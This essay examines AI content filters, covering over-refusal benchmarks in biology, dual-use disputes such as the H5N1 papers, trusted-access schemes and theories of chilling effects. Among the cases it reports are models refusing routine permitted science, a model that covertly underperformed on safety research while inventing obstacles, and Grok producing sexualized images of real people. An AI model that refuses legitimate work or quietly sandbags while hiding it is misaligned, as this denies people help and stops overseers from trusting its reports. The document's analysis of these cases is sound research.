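Limits do not always make art worse. The Oulipo, a mostly French group of writers and mathematicians founded in 1960, invents strict rules and writes by them. One of its members, Georges Perec, wrote *La Disparition* (1969), a novel of about 300 pages without the letter "e". He therefore could not use the French words for father, mother and family ("père", "mère" and "famille"). Perec had lost both parents in the Second World War, and many readers connect the missing letter with them. The book would probably have been worse without the rule.

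A company's blocklist may not inspire writers the way Perec's rule inspired him, even though a blocklist could impose the same rule on a language model. Perec chose the rule, knew exactly what it was, and could drop it whenever he liked. Three years later he published *Les Revenentes*, in which "e" is the only vowel. The rule restricted only spelling, so he could still write about crime, cruelty and sex. The comedians used models that restricted subjects, under rules they had no say in and had to discover by trial and error.

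Artists have sometimes made good use of limits they did not choose. From the 1930s to the 1960s, Hollywood's Production Code restricted what films could show, including long kisses. In *Notorious* (1946), Alfred Hitchcock got around this by having Cary Grant and Ingrid Bergman exchange many short kisses while they talk, and the scene became one of the most famous in the film. But Hitchcock knew the rule, which is much harder to work around for a writer whose AI text generator says only "I can't help with that". Such successes are also easier to see than the losses, because nobody can watch the films that the Code prevented.

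Qin, Fan and Zhu (2026), in *Beyond Compliance*, explored whether refusals could help writers by making them think about when to use AI. They set up a chatbot to refuse ordinary requests, such as one for the start of a story, and showed its refusals to 22 creative writers. The tones ranged from romantic to critical, and one humorous refusal compared the request to "asking a toaster to DJ a wedding". The chatbot explained what an AI can't do, argued that the request was inappropriate, or suggested other activities, such as visiting a café or reading a short story.

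The writers disagreed about which refusals were useful. Their reactions depended on whether they were looking for new ideas or refining existing ones, what they believed about good writing, and what role they wanted the AI to play. In an earlier round, one of eight other writers said a refusal needs "a reasonable reason" to be acceptable.

These results show that refusals might help some writers at some moments, but not that they improve anyone's writing, because Qin and colleagues collected opinions and did not compare finished work. The researchers also relied partly on writers' guesses about how they would react at later stages, since a refusal can stop the work altogether.

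Qin and colleagues suggest letting designers adjust how compliant a chatbot is. If writers could adjust it themselves, a refusal would be more like one of Perec's rules. A novelist could tell the chatbot to refuse to write dialogue, for example, and go back to normal once the draft was finished. This would also suit the comedian who wanted performers to set the filters. Companies could let adults choose how much violence and swearing they want in a story, and perhaps how much sex, though the companies have argued over that. They could not let users turn off the filter on working recipes for poison, because some of the people with the strongest reason to turn it off would want to use the poison.

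## What do restrictions do to science?

Unlike a novelist, a toxicologist may need a working recipe for poison. Knowledge that can serve both good and harmful purposes is called dual use. A health official can use the sentence "This mutation helps the virus attach to human cells" to decide which strains to watch for, but a bioterrorist can use it to decide which one to build. Similarly, a developer can use "The program never checks the length of a username" to fix the flaw, and a hacker can use it to begin an attack.

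Some beneficial research involves handling something dangerous. Anthropic gives the example of live vaccines, which require scientists to grow the pathogen they want to protect people against. Another example is captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, whose developers isolated the components of snake venom that make a victim's blood pressure crash. A filter on extracting toxins from snakes would have hindered them.

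Pannu and Inglesby point out that biologists have been trying for decades to reduce the risks of such research. One of the fiercest disputes among biologists was over which details to leave out of two papers.

### The bird flu papers

In 2011, two teams made versions of the H5N1 bird flu virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu in much the same way as people. Ron Fouchier led one at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka led the other at the University of Wisconsin–Madison. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spread from person to person. The experiments suggested that a few mutations might change that.

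Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka submitted his to *Nature*. In December 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, which advises the US government, recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out the details that would let someone repeat the work. It also wanted the government to find a way to give those details to scientists and health officials who needed them. The board could not force the journals to follow its recommendation.

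Fouchier and Kawaoka objected that health officials needed to know the mutations to recognise a dangerous strain. Kawaoka added that some of the mutations had already appeared in wild viruses. Other scientists thought nobody should have done the experiments. In January 2012 flu researchers paused this kind of work for 60 days, and the pause eventually lasted a year. In February a World Health Organization meeting favoured publishing both papers in full after a delay, partly because nobody had a practical way to share the details with only selected people.

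The board reviewed revised versions in March and changed its mind, voting unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's. By then Fouchier had made clear that the ferrets that caught his virus through the air had not died of it. The Dutch government still required him to get an export licence before sending the final version to *Science*. *Nature* published its paper in May and *Science* in June, with the methods and mutations included.

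The experts spent months on two papers and still disagreed about one of them. A chatbot's filter has to make similar decisions in seconds, with no information about who is asking.

*Biological data governance in an age of AI* (2026), also published in *Science*, proposes restricting a narrow set of pathogen data that could make AI models more dangerous and leaving almost all other data open. More than 100 researchers have endorsed the framework, according to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026), which notes that nobody can take data back once it is on the open web.

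### Galactica's three days

On 15 November 2022, Meta released Galactica, a language model trained on 48 million papers, textbooks and other scientific sources. It could summarise research, write encyclopedia articles and solve equations. The dispute over it was mostly about false science. Users soon got it to write about the history of bears in space and the benefits of eating crushed glass.

Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, tested Galactica on subjects he knew. He found answers that were wrong or biased but sounded authoritative, and warned that they could end up in real scientific papers. Galactica also invented papers and attributed them to real researchers. Its filter blocked some real scholarship too. The researcher Willie Agnew reported that Galactica would produce nothing about racism, queer theory or AIDS, although all three have large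 literatures.

Meta took down the public demonstration of Galactica on 17 November. Yann LeCun, then the company's chief AI scientist, complained that people had been casually misusing it, and compared it to driver assistance, which helps a driver who is still paying attention. Meta had reported that Galactica scored 68.2% on a test of technical equations, compared with 49.0% for OpenAI's GPT-3.

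Three days was too short to show whether the model misled scientists or improved their research, so critics could point only to bad answers and defenders only to good test scores. Meta left the model available for download, so researchers lost only the easy way of using it. OpenAI released ChatGPT less than two weeks later and kept it online even though it also invented references.

### What filters block in biology

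Biologists usually face separate filters as well as the model's own training, and they get far more refusals than tests of the models alone suggest.

*BioSecBench-Refusal* (Wintermute, Bhasin and colleagues, 2026) tested AI agents on 61 routine biology tasks based on published research and 46 invented tasks that concealed a danger. One routine task was to design small proteins that bind to a cobra toxin, as an antivenom developer might. One dangerous task was to plan how to produce a protein described in an attached file. The request did not mention that the protein was toxic.

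In tests of 16 combinations of a model and the software that runs it as an agent, the combinations refused between 7% and 74% of routine tasks and between 1% and 62% of dangerous ones. Nearly all refused routine tasks more often than dangerous ones. In most combinations, the company's filter caused most of the refusals. With GPT-5.5, for example, the filter blocked 40% of routine tasks, and the model itself refused only another 4%.

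The filters apparently reacted to wording. The routine tasks contained many words like "pathogen", while the hazard in the dangerous tasks was in the data. A request to produce "the protein in the attached file" would pass most reviews of its wording, including a review for a list of approved sentences. Models that could examine the data did a little better. When Wintermute and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 and Grok to judge the dangerous tasks instead of doing them, the models correctly refused 14.5% to 19.6%, up from 13%, but filters blocked so many of these runs that the improvement is uncertain.

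The routine tasks came from published work, so a filter that refused them was stricter than the journals. Wintermute and colleagues don't claim, however, that a model should accept every routine task. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* quotes Patrick Boyle, one of the researchers, on using leading models for bioengineering: "my daily experience is one of frustration."

In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) wrote three versions of each of 47 protein-design tasks, keeping the task the same but changing how dangerous the target was. The first version used an ordinary human protein, the second used a protein from a serious pathogen such as the tuberculosis bacterium, and the third used a toxin or a protein from one of the most tightly controlled organisms. They gave every prompt to 19 models five times. The table shows refusal rates for seven of the models.

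| Model | Human protein | Serious pathogen | Toxin or tightly controlled organism | Last minus first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% | 3.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100% | 23.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% | 29.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 91.5% | 100% | 66.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.8% | 2.6% | 17.0% | 13.2 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% | 78.7 |
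| Mistral Large 3 | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.9% | 0.5 |

The last column measures how well a model distinguishes the riskiest targets from harmless ones. Opus 4.7 did much worse than Opus 4.6 because it refused more than twice as many requests about human proteins. Opus 4.6 had already refused every request in the riskiest group, so the extra refusals could not catch any more of those.

However, this measure assumes that a model ought to refuse the riskiest prompts. One of them asks for a protein that binds to a staphylococcus toxin. Such a protein might lead to a treatment, and Wintermute and colleagues counted the similar request about cobra toxin as legitimate research. A model that refused both requests would look more careful in one study and more obstructive in the other.

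Weidener and colleagues also wrote 15 prompts that openly asked for help making something more harmful. Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Grok 4.20 and Kimi K2.6 refused them every time. Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek V3.2 each refused once in 75 attempts. A scientist who switches to a more helpful model may therefore be choosing one that also helps people with bad intentions.

Refusals cause more trouble when a model runs a long experiment than when it answers one question, because a refusal at any step can end the whole job. If each of 20 steps had an independent 5% chance of refusal, and any refusal ended the job, about 36% of jobs would finish (0.95^20).

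### Cancer, soap and Lassa fever

Newer models have continued to block ordinary biology questions. Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked so that people in other fields could use it weeks or months sooner. In an informal test at launch, the website seconds0 gave the model 120 multiple-choice exam questions. Its filter blocked 43, including all 15 on high-school biology, but none on mathematics, philosophy or econometrics. *It blocked us at 'hello'* quotes the immunologist Derya Unutmaz, who complained that the filter treated even the word "cancer" as a biosecurity risk.

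In August Anthropic retrained the filter, which cut the number of biology questions sent to the weaker model by about 85% in the company's own tests. Patients asking about lab results and students learning biology were among those who benefited. But the company still blocked virology, toxicology and molecular design, and acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

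Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick asked several models about saponin, a soap-like plant compound (*Asking open models about molecular biology*, bede.im, 2026). Laboratories use it to burst human cells in a patient's sample so they can remove the human DNA and look for microbes. Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. The older Opus 5 answered, and Quick, an expert in the method, gave it 75%. He gave 85% to two Chinese models that anyone can download, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, at their highest settings. DeepSeek's answer cost five cents. The test had only one question and one grader, but Opus 5.5's refusal was clearly a mistake.

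The case for caution is stronger when the pathogen itself is deadly. In *When AI safety blocks vaccine research*, a scientist describes answering the Nigerian government's call for vaccines against Lassa fever. The scientist wanted help choosing genetic sequences that represented the strains circulating in Nigeria. ChatGPT and Claude gave only limited help because they classed parts of the request as sensitive. DeepSeek went on to help design the fragments of the virus that the vaccine would show to the immune system. The scientist has not yet tested these fragments, so the quality of DeepSeek's help is unknown. The scientist supports safeguards but asks what they achieve if another model will answer.

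### Chemistry, medicine and computer security

Researchers have made fewer measurements outside biology. Maskey, Dras and Naseem studied models that answer questions using documents found by a search, as scientists often want them to (*Steering Over-refusals Towards Safety in Retrieval Augmented Generation*, 2025). They paired harmless questions with three, five or seven passages, and in most sets at least one passage was harmful. Meta's small Llama 3.1 model refused 53.4% of the harmless questions, while Alibaba's Qwen1.5 refused 4.7%. Llama refused questions about chemistry most often, followed by medicine and law.

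Llama's refusals depended on the passages as well as the questions. It rarely refused when all the passages were harmless, but it refused more often as the number of harmful ones rose. This is a problem for a chemist who asks how to dispose of a toxic compound safely, since a search may also return papers on how to make it. Maskey and colleagues reduced Llama's refusals to 4.3% by adjusting its internal activity. They tested only two small, old models, so the percentages are a poor guide to what a chemist would experience with a leading model in 2026.

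Separate filters that anyone can download have the same trouble with disease names. In LatchBio's *Open Source Classifiers Do Not Stop AI Bioweapon Generation*, Meta's Llama Guard 4 blocked 22 of 40 legitimate biology tasks. Five of the six tested filters blocked work on a mouse model of multiple sclerosis, which is not an infectious disease.

In computer security, companies openly block some legitimate work. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) acknowledges that the filters on its public models stop most cybersecurity work. At release, OpenAI allowed GPT-6 Astra to review code and repair flaws but not to write a proof of concept, a small program showing that an attacker could exploit a flaw (OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*). Defenders use a proof of concept to convince a software company that a flaw is serious and then to check that the repair works, but an attacker can develop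 it into a real attack. These descriptions show what the companies intend to block, but not how many defenders lose useful help.

### Which scientists can get past the filters?

The US biosecurity board wanted to give the missing bird flu details only to people with a good reason to see them. AI companies can do something similar more easily, because they run the models on their own servers and can withdraw access later.

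*Know Your Scientist* (2026) argues that checking users' identities would suit biology better than filters do, because software can't yet reliably predict what a new protein will do. It borrows the idea from banks, which have to identify their customers to prevent money laundering. Research institutions would vouch for their scientists, software would compare the model's outputs with known biological sequences, and someone would monitor users for suspicious behaviour. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) similarly proposes stricter checks on users of riskier tools. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026) notes that the framework also tries to keep access fair for legitimate researchers.

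Anthropic and OpenAI already have several such programmes. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* lets the head of an academic or nonprofit laboratory qualify for a plan and then add the laboratory's other researchers. The plan alone does not give biologists and chemists access to the most capable models. A separate Life Sciences Verification Program gives verified professionals looser biology filters on several models, including Mythos, the less restricted counterpart of Fable. Anthropic also offers security teams three levels of access, and they apply for the one that suits their work.

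OpenAI asks organisations for information about themselves and their plans (*Request Trusted Access for Biology Research*). Approved organisations can use its main models for legitimate biology. GPT-Rosalind, which is better at biology and chemistry, requires a separate application. Ostrovsky (2026) reported in *'Too Dangerous to Release' Is Becoming AI's New Normal* that OpenAI initially reserved it for "qualified customers". OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* admits only select institutions that have service agreements with the company, and considers their biosafety and security controls. In the same document, OpenAI concedes that its standard safeguards cause "high friction" for some well-intentioned researchers.

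These rules can exclude honest scientists who lack a suitable institution. In *Censoring policies for Biology in the name of the 'Trusted Access'*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a researcher describes paying for ChatGPT personally because the university has no budget for an account. The researcher suggests that OpenAI could verify individuals by their institutional email addresses or identity cards. That would help this researcher but not an independent scientist, and it would be easier to abuse than a check on a whole laboratory.

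A real scientist may also have bad intentions. In September 2026, Anthropic said it had blocked scientists who used Claude in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*. This supports continuing to monitor people after approving them. It also weakens the case for answering anyone who can ask an expert question, even though an earlier trial found that AI models gave novices no significant help with basic laboratory tasks.

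### Open refusals and hidden failures

On 4 November 2026, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that GPT-6 Astra underperformed on some safety research without saying so. This is a worse problem than a refusal, because a scientist who gets a refusal at least knows that the work hasn't been done. OpenAI's employees had seen Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI presented the work as safety research and about 16% when OpenAI presented it as research to make models more capable.

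OpenAI found that the drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts. Some safety research involves tasks that sound harmful, such as teaching a model to evade monitors, and OpenAI says that openly refusing many of them would arguably have been right. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap. Astra's gap grew during reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause. The company's monitors mostly missed the behaviour.

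A drop from 16% to 10% is a loss of more than a third of the completed work. A researcher who doesn't know this might conclude that a promising safety method had failed and abandon it, but one who gets an open refusal can rephrase the request, apply for access or do the task by hand. A partial answer is also manageable if it is marked as incomplete. About 16% of the responses in *RefusalBench* were of this kind.

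Anthropic deliberately hid Fable 5's original safeguards against using the model to develop rival frontier models. After complaints, the company apologised and decided to make them visible, telling Fortune (2026), "We made the wrong tradeoff". It warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the filters. Visible safeguards still seem better, because researchers can report a block that they can see.

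Restrictions can also make the models themselves harder to test. Fable 5's filters prevented several independent organisations from testing it fully. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, some testers also withheld private questions because Anthropic required users to let it keep prompts and answers for 30 days.

### What science would lose with a fixed list

Current filters still allow a great deal of research. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that AI agents in its biology laboratory had found an unusual pattern of DNA in viruses. Hunt (2026) reports in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* that the finding is controversial. But even a scientist who argues that it is wrong has to describe the new pattern, and nobody could have approved that description before the discovery.

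AI models have also helped with more routine laboratory work. Weidener and colleagues cite an automated laboratory in which GPT-5 reduced the cost of making proteins without living cells by 40%. The laboratory tested more than 36,000 mixtures over six rounds, and the model used the results of each round to plan the next. People prepared the ingredients and handled supplies. Restricted to a fixed list, the model could have chosen only experiments that someone had already written down.

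Templates such as "Mix [amount] of [substance] with [amount] of [substance]" would allow far more experiments, but the company would have to check what goes in the blanks. A blank for a DNA sequence just 30 letters long, for example, could be filled in about 10^18 ways, because DNA has four letters. A list of a billion approved sequences would contain roughly one in a billion of the possible ones.

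A fixed list of sentences could still work for laboratory safety instructions, such as what to do after spilling acid, but it would be useless for explaining an unexpected result, which is often the most valuable part of an experiment.

The harm current filters do to science is smaller and harder to measure. Researchers have counted refused tasks, but nobody has counted delayed discoveries. Many scientists can also switch to another model when one refuses. The burden is uneven, though. Anthropic's own biologists can presumably work without the filters on its public models, while a scientist studying Lassa fever in Nigeria may have to rely on whichever model will answer.

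## Does restricting a machine's sentences chill people's own expression?

A chatbot's refusal to write a sentence does not stop a person from writing it. If a chatbot declines to write a blackmailer's line, a novelist can type "I know which train your sister takes home" in a few seconds. A censorship law is much harsher because it forbids the sentence no matter who writes it. But people sometimes hold back things they are free to say, and legal scholars disagree about why.

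### Fear of a mistaken punishment

Schauer (1978), in *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment*, gave the explanation that most lawyers still use. It begins with the doubts that the Supreme Court later described in *Counterman*, about what a law prohibits and whether a court will judge correctly. Because of them, even a lawful statement carries some risk of punishment, and a rational person weighs this risk against the value of speaking. If speaking is worth *b*, the chance of a mistaken punishment is *p* and the punishment costs *L*, they speak only if

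$$b>pL$$

A crime writer might save one hour on a scene by asking a chatbot for help, but would lose 100 hours of help if the company wrongly closed the account. A 1% chance of closure would cancel the benefit, and at 2% the writer would be better off not asking.

A speaker also bears the whole punishment for a statement but shares its benefit with readers, so people withhold some lawful speech that is worth having. Schauer gives speech a "transcendent value", which makes punishing a lawful statement a worse mistake than failing to punish an unlawful one. On this view the law should leave a margin for error, as *Counterman* does by requiring proof of recklessness.

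For chatbot users, the size of the loss, *L*, matters most. A refusal alone wastes a few seconds, so by Schauer's reasoning it should frighten hardly anyone. A warning or a suspension could frighten many more.

### Following the norm

Penney (2022) argues in *Understanding Chilling Effects* that people don't reason like this. They often don't know what the law says, and psychologists have found that they don't reliably weigh pros and cons as the theory assumes. One review of research described the deterrent effects of criminal punishment as "modest to negligible".

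Penney proposes instead that people who are unsure how to act do what they think others would do. For example, ranchers in Shasta County, California, settled disputes over stray cattle by local custom and ignored their legal rights, partly because they feared gossip. A picture of watching eyes can also make people more honest and cooperative, although some later studies cast doubt on this.

By this account, a chilled person may say something more conventional rather than fall silent. Even without any threat from the company, a crime writer who asks for a blackmail scene and gets a remark about respect might conclude that decent people don't write such scenes, and turn the blackmailer into a gossip.

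The two accounts suggest different remedies. If Schauer is right, a company can reduce the chill with precise rules, fewer false positives and quick appeals. If Penney is right, the company should worry more about how its refusals sound. Penney still gives fear of punishment a role and predicts a larger effect when the threat is more personal, so a warning addressed to one user should chill expression more than a page of general rules.

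### Four possible effects of a refusal

| Effect | What might happen to the blackmail scene |
|---|---|
| Lost aid | The novelist writes it without help, or runs out of time |
| Signal | The novelist decides that it is in poor taste and cuts it |
| Fear | The novelist never shows it to the chatbot, in case the company closes the account |
| Habit | After years of refusals, the novelist no longer thinks of blackmail plots |

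Losing the machine's help makes the scene harder to write but gives the novelist no reason to avoid the subject, so it is not a chilling effect. It is also the easiest of the four to measure.

Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, used the randomness in how chatbots choose their words, which sometimes leads a model to refuse one user's request and grant a nearly identical request from another. In one pair, two people asked a model called Vicuna for the kind of speech gangsters give their younger brothers, "a little more violent". The person it refused left, and the other carried on.

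Kireyev compared thousands of conversations this way, using only requests with some sign of risk from two public collections of chats. The collections had enough data for 13 samples, each covering one model and one group of users. In seven, a refusal made the user 2.9 to 17.4 percentage points less likely to send another message. The other six showed no clear effect. The drop was largest for the original GPT-4 of March 2023 and had shrunk to 9.8 points by the January 2024 version.

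Refusals did not discourage some users. In a sample of GPT-3.5 conversations, 78% of the messages people typed after a refusal repeated the request or pushed it further.

This method is much better than comparing refused users with others, since people who make risky requests tend to leave sooner anyway. For one model, the simple comparison gave a drop of 21 points and this method a drop of about 3. But the logs end when the user leaves, so it is unknown whether the person who wanted the gangster's speech wrote it alone, opened another chatbot or gave up the idea. Only giving up would be a loss of expression. The models are also old, and many of the users were enthusiasts testing them.

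### Does a refusal make a subject seem improper?

Some refusals do sound like moral judgments. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025), which tested models over time on texts drawn mostly from Wikipedia, quotes a reply in which a model declined to repeat a passage because it contained "derogatory stereotypes about protected groups". An encyclopedia may have to describe a stereotype to explain it. The models' reasons also seemed inconsistent across similar material, so they would confuse anyone who took them as a guide to good taste.

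Wording affects how people feel about a reply. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 480 people judge 3,840 pairs of requests and replies. Partial answers reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with flat refusals, while the user's actual motive made almost no difference.

But people can dislike a refusal without accepting its message. The comedians who got a statement about respect and inclusion instead of a joke complained about it, which suggests that some people reject the message. Zheng and colleagues did not test whether anyone came away thinking that the subject itself was improper, so this effect remains a plausible guess.

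### Warnings, bans and a hidden counter

*I Cannot Write This Because It Violates Our Content Policy* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) provides more direct evidence of fear. The University of Chicago team read the policies of 14 tools that generate text or images, including ChatGPT, Claude and Midjourney. They then searched seven Reddit forums for words such as "censor", "ban" and "appeal", kept 1,123 posts about moderation, and analysed a random 130 of them, along with 3,839 comments.

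The complaints fit Schauer's account closely. A Midjourney user could not tell whether a rule about nudity covered a man's bare chest. The word "headshot" got a portrait request blocked, presumably because it can also mean a shooting. OpenAI closed one user's account over an innocent mistake, and the user waited five months to get it back. Another user believed that every blocked prompt counted towards a secret total that would end in a ban. Only five of the 14 tools clearly explained how to appeal, and most of those appeals were for restricted accounts, not blocked requests.

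One user of DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator, described "becoming afraid of triggering arbitrary warnings, and then just not trying anything", and eventually stopped using the tool. The warnings had a chilling effect, at least on what this one person asked a machine to make.

The study can't show how common this is. Its search terms were bound to find complaints, and it covered only posts up to October 2024. Some users praised the filters for blocking pornographic fakes of real people. Several of the clearest examples come from image generators, where a block may restrict people more, because someone who can't draw may have no other way to make the picture, while a novelist can still write a refused scene.

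### Being watched

Users may also worry about who reads their conversations. Christakis (2026) reviewed the terms of the main chatbots in *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* and found that every provider reserves the right to let people read what users type. Some chats that staff have reviewed can stay on file for up to three years after the user deletes them.

Most research on the fear of being watched is about governments, so it applies to chatbots only indirectly. *Dataveillance inhibits legitimate communication* (Festic, Büchi and colleagues, 2026) summarises the main studies. Several study the effects of the June 2013 disclosures about the US National Security Agency's monitoring of the internet. Penney counted more than 81 million visits to 48 Wikipedia articles on sensitive subjects, before and after the news, and found that visits fell significantly. Other researchers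 found a similar fall in sensitive Google searches. In a survey of American writers that Penney cites, 28% said they had cut back on or avoided some online activities for fear of surveillance.

These people had more to fear than a chatbot user does. A government can put someone on a watch list or in prison, but a company can usually do no worse than close an account. Also, the Wikipedia study measured reading, not writing.

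Festic and colleagues ran an experiment on everyday internet use with 827 people in German-speaking Switzerland. Over six weeks, each person received up to 19 news articles on sensitive subjects, of which about 70%, chosen at random, mentioned the collection of personal data. For example, one article reported a new abortion ban in some US states, while the version that mentioned data collection described women deleting period-tracking apps because of the ban. After reading articles that mentioned data collection, people were 0.17 points less comfortable giving their opinion online, on a five-point scale. The odds that they felt comfortable searching for information on the subject fell by 13%, and the odds that they would answer a personal question fell by 23%.

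These effects are small, and they concern how comfortable people felt more than what they wrote. But the articles only reminded participants of something they already knew. A warning from a chatbot company is more personal, so according to Penney's theory it should have a larger effect.

Elizabeth Stoycheff's 2023 experiment, also summarized by Festic and colleagues, is closer to the question of filters. She showed 540 Americans a website with either a notice about tracking or a sign of content moderation. Both put people in a worse mood, but only the tracking notice made them hold back. After Germany passed a law to reduce hate speech on social media, researchers examined more than seven million Facebook comments and found slightly more deletions but no other sign of self-censorship. Both results suggest that people mind being watched more than they mind a filter. A chatbot may both watch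 and filter, since the same system that blocks a message can flag the account.

People who already use chatbots are not generally reluctant to confide in them. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) reports that 8 of 22 participants deliberately limited what they told a chatbot, while 4 told it more than they would have told a person, because it did not judge them. The 300 people who donated 825,000 ChatGPT exchanges for *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) asked more about health and mental health over time and shared more personal information. In an experiment with 188 people, *Disclose with Care* (2026) found that people interviewed by a chatbot on a sensitive subject commonly said too much.

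This is good evidence against a broad chill, but it could miss a narrow one. The people most afraid of being watched are unlikely to donate their conversations to researchers, and someone who tells ChatGPT about their insomnia may still avoid asking it for a murder scene.

### Do the effects build up?

Small effects could matter a great deal if they accumulated over years, but in the Swiss experiment they mostly did not accumulate. People who happened to get more of the articles about data collection were somewhat less comfortable searching, but not reliably less comfortable giving opinions or personal details. Six weeks is a short time to form a habit, though, and nearly everyone got many such articles, so differences between people were hard to detect.

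A chatbot might shape habits more by what it suggests than by what it refuses. In *Bowling with ChatGPT*, conversations in which the user followed a suggestion from the model became four times as common. A writer who usually accepts the next suggestion will rarely reach a subject that the model avoids, and may never see a refusal. In a University of Chicago summary, Gao similarly warns that poor moderation could shift people's expression "from their original purpose". This is still a prediction, because nobody has followed writers for long enough to test it.

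### Can people simply switch?

The main reply to these worries is that users can switch to another product. A company's filter applies only to its own product, unlike a censorship law, which applies to every publisher in the country. People switch when they care enough. After the 2013 disclosures, use of DuckDuckGo, a search engine that promises more privacy than Google, rose sharply. When ChatGPT stopped imitating living authors, Gemini still did so. Fiction writers can also use NovelAI, which had so little moderation that Gao and colleagues left its forum out of their study.

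Money is not usually the obstacle. A model with eight billion parameters, stored at four bits each, takes up about four gigabytes and can run on many laptops. One with a trillion parameters needs about 500 gigabytes, far more than a home computer has, but companies rent out access to large downloadable models cheaply. DeepSeek's answer about saponin, for example, cost five cents.

Lack of skill and knowledge is a bigger obstacle. A user has to know that other models exist, judge which is good enough, and perhaps install software. Downloadable models such as Llama 3 and DeepSeek's R1 also refuse some requests. Users can retrain these models to refuse less, but few novelists know how.

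The products also vary less than their number suggests. Gao and colleagues note that most people use only a few tools. Of the 14 tools they studied, 13 banned the same four broad kinds of content: harmful content, misleading content, sexual or violent content, and content that violates other people's rights. Kireyev points out that many smaller apps for role-play or companionship run on a large company's model. A writer who changes apps after a refusal may therefore get the same model under another name.

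Switching to another model helps most with lost aid, because the user knows what is missing. It can also relieve fear, especially if the new model runs on the user's own computer, where no company can read the drafts or close the account. It does little about the signal or the habit. For example, a novelist who has come to think of blackmail as distasteful has no reason to look for a chatbot that will write about it.

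An unfiltered model would write a blackmail threat for someone who means to send it. Helen Norton's article *Fear and Free Speech* (2025), whose abstract appears on LexBlog, argues that people who fear violence from a speaker often say less. If a restriction prevents some threats, it may protect the expression of the people who would have received them. Any estimate of how much filters reduce people's speech should take this protection into account.

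### An experiment that would settle it

Researchers have shown that refusals end some conversations, and have found at least one person who stopped trying after too many warnings. The claim that people then write less freely on their own is an inference from studies of surveillance. A randomised trial could test it directly.

Researchers could give four groups of writers the same chatbot for three months, varying how it responds to requests about one harmless subject, such as blackmail in fiction. It would help the first group as usual, decline in neutral words for the second, add a moral comment for the third, and warn the fourth that further requests might lead to a suspension. At the end, everyone would write a short story without AI, and readers who did not know which group each writer was in would count the stories that involve blackmail. If 20% of one group's stories involved blackmail,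 the researchers would need about 900 writers per group for an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 15% in another.

Nobody would have a chatbot for the final story, so losing its help could not directly explain a difference between the groups. If people wrote fewer blackmail stories after moral comments than after neutral refusals, that would support Penney's account. On Schauer's account, the warnings would mainly affect what people asked the chatbot during the three months, because a suspension is no threat to someone writing by hand. A second story six months later would show whether a habit had formed. The trial would also avoid an ethical problem Kireyev describes. Testing a looser policy means granting risky requests, but this trial would only involve refusing harmless ones.

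A cheaper study could extend Kireyev's method. One of the two chat collections labels conversations by user, so researchers could check whether people a model had refused by chance were less likely to raise the subject again weeks later. That would show whether refusals change what people ask a machine, but measuring any effect on what people write themselves would still require the stories written by hand.

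## Which harms can be seen and prevented, and which are speculative?

A restriction that makes a novelist give up a scene is easier to justify if it protects someone else from harm. People who argue about AI often divide harms into observed and speculative. An observed harm has happened, with identifiable victims and a traceable cause. A speculative harm is one that people predict from an argument or a model but have not yet seen. Many cases fit neither definition. When a teenager dies and the parents blame a chatbot, the victim is identifiable, but the two sides disagree about the cause.

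It is better to ask four separate questions about each harm: whether it has happened, whether there is an identifiable victim, whether anyone has traced how the machine's output led to it, and whether blocking the output would have prevented it.

A harm can pass the first three tests and fail the last. Suppose a stalker gets a chatbot to write "I know which train your sister takes home" and sends it to a former colleague. The threat is real, the colleague can take it to the police, and the chat log shows where the wording came from. But the stalker could have typed the line without help, so a filter would have prevented very little.

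The table applies the tests to four harms, as things stood in early December 2026.

| Harm | Has it happened? | Identifiable victim? | Path traced? | Would blocking have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual images of real people made with Grok | Yes | Yes | Yes | Largely, on that service |
| Suicides after long conversations with chatbots | The deaths have | Yes | Disputed in court | Unknown |
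| Cyberattacks aided by AI | Yes | Yes | To the tools, less often to the attackers | Only in part |
| A biological attack aided by a chatbot | No publicly known case | No | Only for some steps, in experiments | Unknown |

### Sexual images of real people

Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI (since renamed SpaceXSI), has a public account on the social network X. On 31 December 2025, Musk posted a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini. Users then flooded the account with requests to undress women and children in real photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, about 14 times as many as in the previous nine.

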